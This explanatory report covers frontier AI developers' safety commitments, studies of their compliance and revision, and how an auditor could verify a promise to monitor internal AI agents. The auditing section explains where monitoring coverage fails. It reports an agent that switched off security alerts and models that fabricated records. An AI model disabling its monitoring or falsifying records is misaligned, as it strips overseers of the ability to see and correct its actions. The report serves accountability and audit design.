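# Verifying and Enforcing AI Developers' Safety Commitments: When Regulators and Rival Labs Can Rely on Them

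## What do AI developers promise about safety, and who depends on those promises?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will assess, limit or disclose the risks of their systems. The promises with the highest stakes come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These promises mostly concern severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three areas of capability that might lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

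A safety framework is a published document that states which risks an AI developer tracks, what triggers stronger safeguards, and who decides. Governments have begun to base laws on these frameworks, and competitors consider them when making their own plans, but neither can see most of what happens inside the company that made the promises.

### Four kinds of promise

Commitments differ in what a company would have to do to break them. The simplest is a promise to disclose information. In July 2023 seven US companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One commits them to publish a report for every significant new model, covering its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a report exists, but it is harder to tell whether it is complete, because a company may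 leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

A second kind of promise concerns procedure. The same seven companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its failures, for all major releases within that scope. This does not settle what happens if red-teaming finds a serious flaw, and a company that releases the model anyway has still done the red-teaming it promised.

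Conditional promises are meant to close that gap by committing a company to add a particular safeguard or stop if its model reaches a specified capability. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. At that point OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

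On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have met this condition by reaching the Critical level. The company confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which it judged sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. But under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI therefore decides both whether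 a model has met the condition and whether its own response is sufficient.

The most ambitious kind is a promise that risk will stay below some level. Sixteen companies made one in May 2024, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. A promise about outcomes is the hardest kind to check because nobody can directly observe the probability of a catastrophe. The words "they assess" also leave the estimate to the developer.

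Anthropic has since withdrawn an outcome promise of its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the commitment in earlier editions to bring the risk from its models down to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes no unilateral commitment to those recommendations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, on balance favoured honesty about such constraints over promises that a company won't follow in practice. It added that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies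 react. That seems right, but anyone who had planned around the older promise has still lost it.

Most frameworks mix these kinds of promises, sometimes on one page. Anthropic's current policy contains a disclosure promise (a risk report every three to six months explaining how much risk it thinks its models pose and why), a procedural promise (a third-party review of compliance about once a year) and some conditional promises that depend on what competitors do. Anyone judging whether a framework is reliable therefore has to assess each clause separately.

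### From pledges to law

In the rest of the 2023 White House list, the companies agreed to share information about dangers with governments and one another, to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised tools for identifying AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Some items called for outside oversight, but the Associated Press noted at the time that they did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). The companies intended the list to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

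Developers began publishing safety frameworks a few months later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own in December. The UK government described the same structure in guidance that year: developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and are ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

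People who work on these policies call the structure an if-then commitment. Its best-known defence is that it is provisional. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core. AI has no comparable record, the systems of most concern did not yet exist when Karnofsky wrote, and a mature discipline of AI risk management could take decades to build. On this view, it is better to publish a vague commitment, try it and fix it.

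The argument is good for the people writing the frameworks but less reassuring for those who rely on them, because a promise that its developer may revise at any time can change before anyone has reason to invoke it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The Seoul commitments turned a practice of a few companies into an expectation for the industry. Each signatory was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, setting out its thresholds, planned safeguards and the process it would follow if a model crossed a threshold. Signatories could later change their approach if they explained the change publicly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve included some safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set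 out conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

The frameworks began to move into law in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to its AI Act, commits signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026 OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both regimes. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in place and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company's promises on the same subject may therefore have different legal standing depending on which document contains them.

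### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Outsiders can test a released AI model to some extent, but many of the claims in a safety framework concern things that stay inside the company: earlier versions of the model without safeguards, logs of what it did during training, the security around its weights, and what staff believe about these things.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that their employers held "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their protections. The companies, they wrote, had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported that the signatories also objected to broad confidentiality agreements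 that kept them from raising concerns outside the company. OpenAI answered that staff had an anonymous hotline and other internal channels, and that some secrecy protects the technology from malicious actors. Both sides have a point, because a full account of how a developer guards its model weights would help an auditor assess its security but would also help someone trying to steal the weights.

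The gap persists even when a developer publishes a lot. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive each risk report unredacted. The company may remove trade secrets, security details and other sensitive material from the public version, but it must disclose that it has done so.

Much of the risk also arises before release. In 2026, AI agents running an OpenAI test of hacking ability compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A promise to test models before release would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a test. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. It also disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training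 run in which a model used tools. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's published framework.

Governments could ask developers for more information, and ask for it earlier. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) discusses the Seoul commitments and lists what a developer might tell the authorities about a planned training run: its start and end dates, its computing power, the location of the computers, the capabilities the developer expects, and whether those capabilities will approach a risk threshold. Outsiders can see hardly any of this, and the developer knows most of it in advance.

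### Checking, relying and answering for it

Verification, reliance and accountability are easy to confuse. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's claim that it tested a model for two weeks before release. Reliance means acting on the claim without repeating the check, as a regulator does when it lets the release go ahead. Accountability means the company has to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

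Verification, enforcement and reliance can each exist without the others. A journalist may establish that a promised report never appeared but have no power to act on it. A regulator may have the power to fine a company but lack access to the logs needed to determine whether a fine is due. People regularly rely on promises that nobody has verified, often because the alternative is to do without the product.

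Verification can address compliance, which is whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires, or adequacy, which is whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Suppose a company promises to give each new model a multiple-choice exam in biology and to add safeguards if the model scores above 95%. It tests every new model and publishes the scores, which are 80%, 88% and 93%, so it has complied fully. But if a model that scores 85% can already guide a novice through making a pathogen, the framework is close to worthless, and a compliance audit would not reveal that.

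A developer can also break a commitment without reducing safety. Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) includes a 2024 admission that one round of evaluations finished three days late. That was a breach, but it probably made no one less safe.

Under the Seoul text, signatories are to explain what part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and, separately, their adherence to it. In practice, adherence is easier to hand to a reviewer. Anthropic's annual third-party review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The company also wants outside experts to comment on the reasoning in its risk reports, which is much closer to assessing adequacy. But its policy requires this only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company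 requests it.

### Who relies on whom

Regulators rely on developers, most obviously for information. A law that requires a company to follow its own safety framework starts from the company's account of the danger, and government testers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to give them access or the law requires it to.

Developers also rely on their rivals, because some make their own safeguards depend on what they believe about other companies' safeguards. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that critics singled out (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic, by contrast, promises to match its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own work until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable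 model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to know whether this condition applies.

Developers also depend on regulators. They need governments to keep secret any security details or unreleased results they share, and a company that holds back a model needs some assurance that the authorities will ask the same of other developers. Anthropic's policy describes third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers as probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations, because no single company can do so.

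Regulators also depend on one another. Under the Seoul commitments, developers should share information they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. People in other countries use the same models, and their governments may have to rely on the home government's account of what it has seen. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk and, as the UK government announced, to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. Without shared standards of this kind, regulators in one country cannot be sure what another country means when it finds a model safe enough.

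## Have developers kept their safety commitments?

Sixteen companies eventually signed the 2023 White House commitments, and by the end of 2024 they had published evidence of keeping a little over half of what they promised. This estimate comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored each company on its public record. It is the most systematic assessment so far of whether AI developers keep their commitments, but because it relies on public evidence, a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promises.

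### The White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For red-teaming, for example, the three indicators were whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover all the risks named in the commitment. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 judgements, and supplied a source and a quotation for each. The two agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision. The team counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

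OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. The average across all 16 companies was 53%.

The scores varied even more between commitments:

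| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

(The last row has two figures because one of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks and its summary gives the company none.)

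The highest average, for identifying AI-generated content, includes marks that half the companies earned by default because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The lowest average, for securing model weights, may understate what companies did. They have good reason to keep their defences secret, and none had promised to describe them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it, and the study cannot distinguish the two. Still, companies could have disclosed something, since at least one had published evidence for every indicator on weight security.

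The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The companies committed only to work on "protecting children", and the researchers credited any constructive step. But they rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but for that commitment the researchers credited only information that went beyond public disclosure.

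The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have run the same tests without signing. The 53% is best read as the share of commitments that an outsider could confirm from company documents. Actual compliance could be much higher, though it might be lower on the vaguer commitments.

### Who published a framework

The promise that companies made at Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check because it called for a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on February 10, 2025. Nine days later, the Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave six of them an F. The highest grade, a B-, went to Anthropic. The grades partly reflect its view of what a good framework contains, so its list of failures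 includes Meta, which did publish a framework.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published a safety framework. It includes ten of the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI have published nothing. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung has issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risk. Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax have not. Eight of the twenty signatories therefore lack a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out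 that the failure is not specifically Chinese.

xAI was late. It had a draft ready for the Paris summit, made up largely of placeholders according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account written for the Midas Project. The fuller version followed in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

Some of these gaps remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence collected until June 3, 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said the index penalises developers who release their weights openly, since their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has yet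 to publish the framework it promised two years earlier. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it said.

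### Three disputed releases

In the best-documented disputes, the two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the commitment covered the model in question. The Midas Project brought or publicised all three cases below, so much of the detail comes from one side.

The first concerns OpenAI. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold is "required to have robust and effective safeguards" before deployment. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, however, OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

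The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misalignment that its framework calls for in models with high cybersecurity risk, and had thereby also broken California's new AI safety law. Fortune (2026) explained that these protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording, which it had tried to clarify in the safety report, was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra protections only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help.

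According to Gallagher, two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it therefore cannot know when to apply the safeguards that depend on that capability. OpenAI also resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in a document it released with the model, and no outside body had the authority to settle the matter before release. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 experts asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale use inside the company.

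Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before it answers. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google published no new risk evaluation with the update. When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

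A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that people used a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation. The inference is plausible but unproven, and longer reasoning could explain some of the jump in the score. The quoted clause also requires Google to run evaluations but does not mention publishing them. If Google ran the extra tests, it may have kept its promise as worded, but outsiders have no way to confirm that.

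Even a numerical limit can leave room for argument about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI set a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure. In Gallagher's account, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a coding agent, which acts on its own, than in a chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

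xAI's reply is the hardest of the three to defend, because the published limit, as Gallagher describes it, does not exempt coding models. However, the framework may have promised less than it seemed to. METR quotes its first page, which describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk. A lawyer might cite the word "may" to argue that the 50% figure was not a firm rule, though a reader would take it for one.

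### Changing the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. This problem is separate from non-compliance, because a reviewer who compares the company's conduct with its current framework will find no violation.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and followed individual commitments through twelve revisions, recording each change to what a company was bound to do. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in this way, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so these 230 make up a little under half of all the changes. Counting changes doesn't show whether the additions made up for the losses.

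Readers of the companies' own announcements would have missed many of these changes. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or an explanatory post, and Zhu checked whether someone reading only that account would learn what had changed and in which direction. They would not have learned this for 64% of the changes, and weakenings went unidentified more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%). The overall figure falls to 30% if the company only has to name the general class of commitment it altered.

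Zhu gives the example of Google DeepMind, whose threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", which removed the one number an outsider could have checked. The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI did not explain any of its four revisions covered by the study, despite the promise at Seoul to explain changes publicly.

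Language models from Anthropic, one of the companies studied, did much of the coding behind these results. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Anthropic models recoded a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change clearly. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about what is new.

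The seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the index's grades as opinion, but anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing the companies' old and new texts.

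### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, involved more changes than any other revision in Zhu's study. The policy had included some form of pause from the beginning. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The comparison below draws on GovAI's and Zhu's analyses.

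| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses development and deployment if it cannot put the required safeguards in place before the next capability level | Dropped; a narrower promise to delay depends on rivals' conduct |
| RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard of protection for model weights | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
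| List of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Anthropic commits to maintain it | Removed |
| Security audits | Part of the policy | Moved to a separate compliance document |
| Safeguards already in use | In force | Not lowered |
| Reporting | Assessments of individual models | Adds Risk Reports on overall risk |
| Future work | No equivalent | Adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of non-binding goals |

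Zhu counted 69 commitments in version 2.2. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of them, strengthened four, and added 26 new ones. The company publishes a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, for most of its revisions, but not for this one. In its announcement, it explained at length why it was loosening the commitments it had made regardless of what its rivals did. But 27 of the 86 changes were in areas the announcement never mentioned, including the removal of the capability list and the relocation of the security audits.

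Anthropic wrote its compliance document to satisfy California's law. Gallagher argues that the document is much thinner than the old policy, so Anthropic's detailed promises are voluntary and its legally binding ones are vague. According to Zhu, the company has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the document from the website that hosts it. Outsiders can therefore no longer check Anthropic's published list of what changed between versions.

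Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. It said version 3.0 drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The second reason was competition, and one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier defended if-then commitments as provisional, led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He granted that people had nonetheless easily come away with the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

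Critics saw this concession as the central issue. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic staff had talked about revising the policy as they learned more about what worked, but had never said that it applied only if every other company adopted a similar one. The commenter wrote that the policy could have stated this condition if it had been one. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

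Karnofsky has the better argument that Anthropic did not breach its commitment, since the old policy allowed revisions and Anthropic made them openly. But the critics are right about the people who relied on that commitment. Anyone who supported the company, worked for it or argued against regulation because it had promised to pause was relying on a term that Anthropic could remove. Anthropic removed it because competitors kept going, which was foreseeable in 2023.

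### Telling learning from retreat

If the first frameworks were rough versions to learn from, as Karnofsky argued in 2024, revision was always part of the plan. A framework that never changed would tie a company to tests that no longer measured anything useful. People who write rules under great uncertainty may also promise too much, and correcting those promises would produce the tilt towards weaker commitments that Zhu found.

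Karnofsky made a better argument for version 3 than the general one about flexibility. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher), because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But if a strict promise gives a company an incentive to misjudge its own tests, the promise may damage the evidence it depends on. This problem with if-then commitments was hard to discover without trying them.

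Anthropic could have dealt with the same pressure without dropping its promise to pause, by letting someone with less to lose from a pause judge the models' capabilities. A revision looks like learning when the company identifies what was wrong with the old rule and replaces it with one that does the same job. The Risk Reports partly meet this test because they show outsiders the total risk, which assessments of individual models did not. But they do not replace the pause, because they can describe a danger without requiring the company to stop.

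The stated reason for a change also matters. Evidence that a test was faulty or that a safeguard did not work is a reason to think the old rule was mistaken. Rivals' behaviour may justify a change, but it is not evidence that the danger is smaller than the company used to think. By this standard, version 3's treatment of the pause was a retreat, although the company announced it.

The timing of a rule change is also evidence of its motive. A company has less to gain from rewriting a rule well before any model comes near it than from doing so when the rule is about to delay a product. OpenAI issued its clarification about long-range autonomy with the model it excused, which is the main reason to be suspicious of the clarification, even if it was sincere. If companies gave some notice before a weaker rule took effect, people who had relied on the old one could object or make other plans.

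None of this is possible unless outsiders can see what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. This would take little effort, since developers already have both texts and could do most of it with a redline, a marked-up comparison of the two. Zhu examined one revision that Anthropic published with a redline, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes. The accompanying changelog and version history failed to identify two of them clearly.

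## What would it take to verify a safety commitment?

An outside reviewer has to settle what a safety commitment means before collecting evidence, because disputes are often about what the promise covered. The reviewer then lists what would show that the commitment was broken, identifies the records and people that could reveal it, runs the tests, and states what doubt remains.

A company might promise, "We monitor all internal AI agent activity." An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and AI developers use agents heavily in their own research. Monitoring could help the company catch an agent that steals a password or sabotages an experiment. But nearly every word of the promise needs a definition before anyone can check it.

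### Turning the promise into a claim that can fail

"Monitor" could mean that the company stores a log, that software scans the log for suspicious actions, or that a person reads it. "All" may or may not include training runs, safety tests and agents that an employee starts on a laptop. The promise also sets no time limit, although an alert that arrives a week later is little use against an agent that can do damage within an hour.

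A checkable version might read: "Between July 1 and September 30, every run in which one of our models could use tools on company systems produced a complete log, software scanned the log within an hour, and a person reviewed every serious alert within a day." The company may object that it never meant anything so strict. If so, it is better for everyone to find out before the review.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes a standard way to do this translation, borrowed from finance and information security. The reviewer first writes down an objective, meaning an outcome that must hold if the company is keeping its commitment, and then lists the controls that support it. In the paper's example, the objective is that a developer's argument for a model's safety stays accurate after release. The controls include naming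 two staff members to monitor the argument and meeting about it after every release. The reviewer gives each control a yes or a no, which makes the review much easier to carry out, but a company could get a yes on every control and still miss the objective if the controls are weak.

The next step is to list what would prove the claim false. For the monitoring promise, that could be a run with no log, a log that omits some of the agent's actions, a log the software never scanned, or a serious alert that nobody opened. It could also be a category of runs that the company never connected to its monitoring system, like the training runs that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A missing category is the hardest failure to find because it leaves no trace in the monitoring records.

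### What each kind of evidence can establish

Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers: structural (how the company intends to govern itself), procedural (how it turns those intentions into processes), operational (what staff do in practice) and technical (the models, logs and infrastructure themselves). The later tiers support firmer conclusions but expose more secrets. Applied to the monitoring promise, the main sources would work roughly as follows:

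| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Someone is responsible for monitoring, and the system's design covers every run | Whether the system works as designed and whether staff use it |
| Interviews | Staff know the rule; they may reveal exceptions that no document mentions | Gaps that staff do not know about or are afraid to mention |
| A sample of logs | The software scanned the sampled runs, and people dealt with the alerts | Runs outside the sample or missing from the list |
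| Continuous access | New runs enter the monitoring system as they start, and lapses show up quickly | Activity that bypasses the recorded systems, and whether the monitor recognises well-hidden sabotage |

Auditors distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as designed. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. A reviewer who read only the documents would have concluded that the company was well run. For the same reason, Gomez and colleagues say that an auditor without access to operational or technical evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence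 weakens the conclusion.

Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out, but employees may hold back. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, and pay that depends on releasing the model. Lawyers may also worry that a record of known dangers could help prove negligence in court. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers reduce the problem, but an auditor should still treat silence as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

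Even technical evidence may be gone before the auditor arrives. Gomez and colleagues give a sample audit finding in which a company had deleted the relevant logs under its ordinary retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. An auditor of the monitoring promise should therefore ask early how long the company keeps its logs.

### What 150 clean runs can show

Suppose the company's agents completed 100,000 runs between July and September, and 2,000 of them (2%) went unmonitored. An auditor checks 150 runs chosen at random. Each has a 98% chance of having been monitored, so the chance of finding no unmonitored runs is 0.98^150, or about 5%. If the auditor finds none, they can say that a monitoring gap of 2% or more is unlikely, because the sample would have revealed a gap that size about 95% of the time.

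But the company promised to monitor all activity. If only 100 runs (0.1%) went unmonitored, a random sample of 150 would miss all of them 86% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. No sample can rule out a single unmonitored run, and one may be enough for an agent to copy the model's weights. An auditor who is worried about a rare type of run should sample it separately. If training runs make up 1% of the list, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of including none.

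These calculations hold only if the auditor chooses the sample. A company that picks the 150 runs itself can pick monitored ones, and the audit will then find no missed runs, however many there were. This can happen without bad faith, because staff who have to produce 150 logs will fetch the ones that are easy to find, and runs that were never logged can't be among them.

The list of runs must also be complete, so it has to come from a source independent of the monitoring system, such as the records of which jobs used the company's computers. The monitoring system lists only the runs it monitored. In the example, it would list 98,000 runs, and the auditor could check every one of them without discovering the other 2,000.

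Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "compute accounting" for the systematic version of this, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power to confirm that it matches what the company says and to find significant undisclosed runs. They concede that this is technically difficult and that less intensive audits will probably have to rely on the company's own statements. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

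Finally, the logs have to be accurate, and agents can interfere with them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. OpenAI's audits have also found models fabricating records without telling the user. An auditor should therefore check whether agents can alter or disable the systems that record them.

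A careful auditor might then report that 150 runs, drawn at random from the company's computing records for July to September, all had complete logs that the monitoring software had scanned on time. The auditor would add that the sample could easily have missed a gap affecting less than 2% of runs, that the audit did not cover agents on employees' laptops, and that nobody tested whether the software recognises sabotage. Brundage and colleagues also propose that such findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, for example when the company replaces its monitoring software.

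### Four levels of assurance

How much of this work is worth doing depends on the stakes and how far people trust the company. There is no agreed standard for an adequate AI audit, and California has asked a group of experts whether to set one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

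| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Assumption about the company's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One AI system | Use of several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Its statements are largely true |
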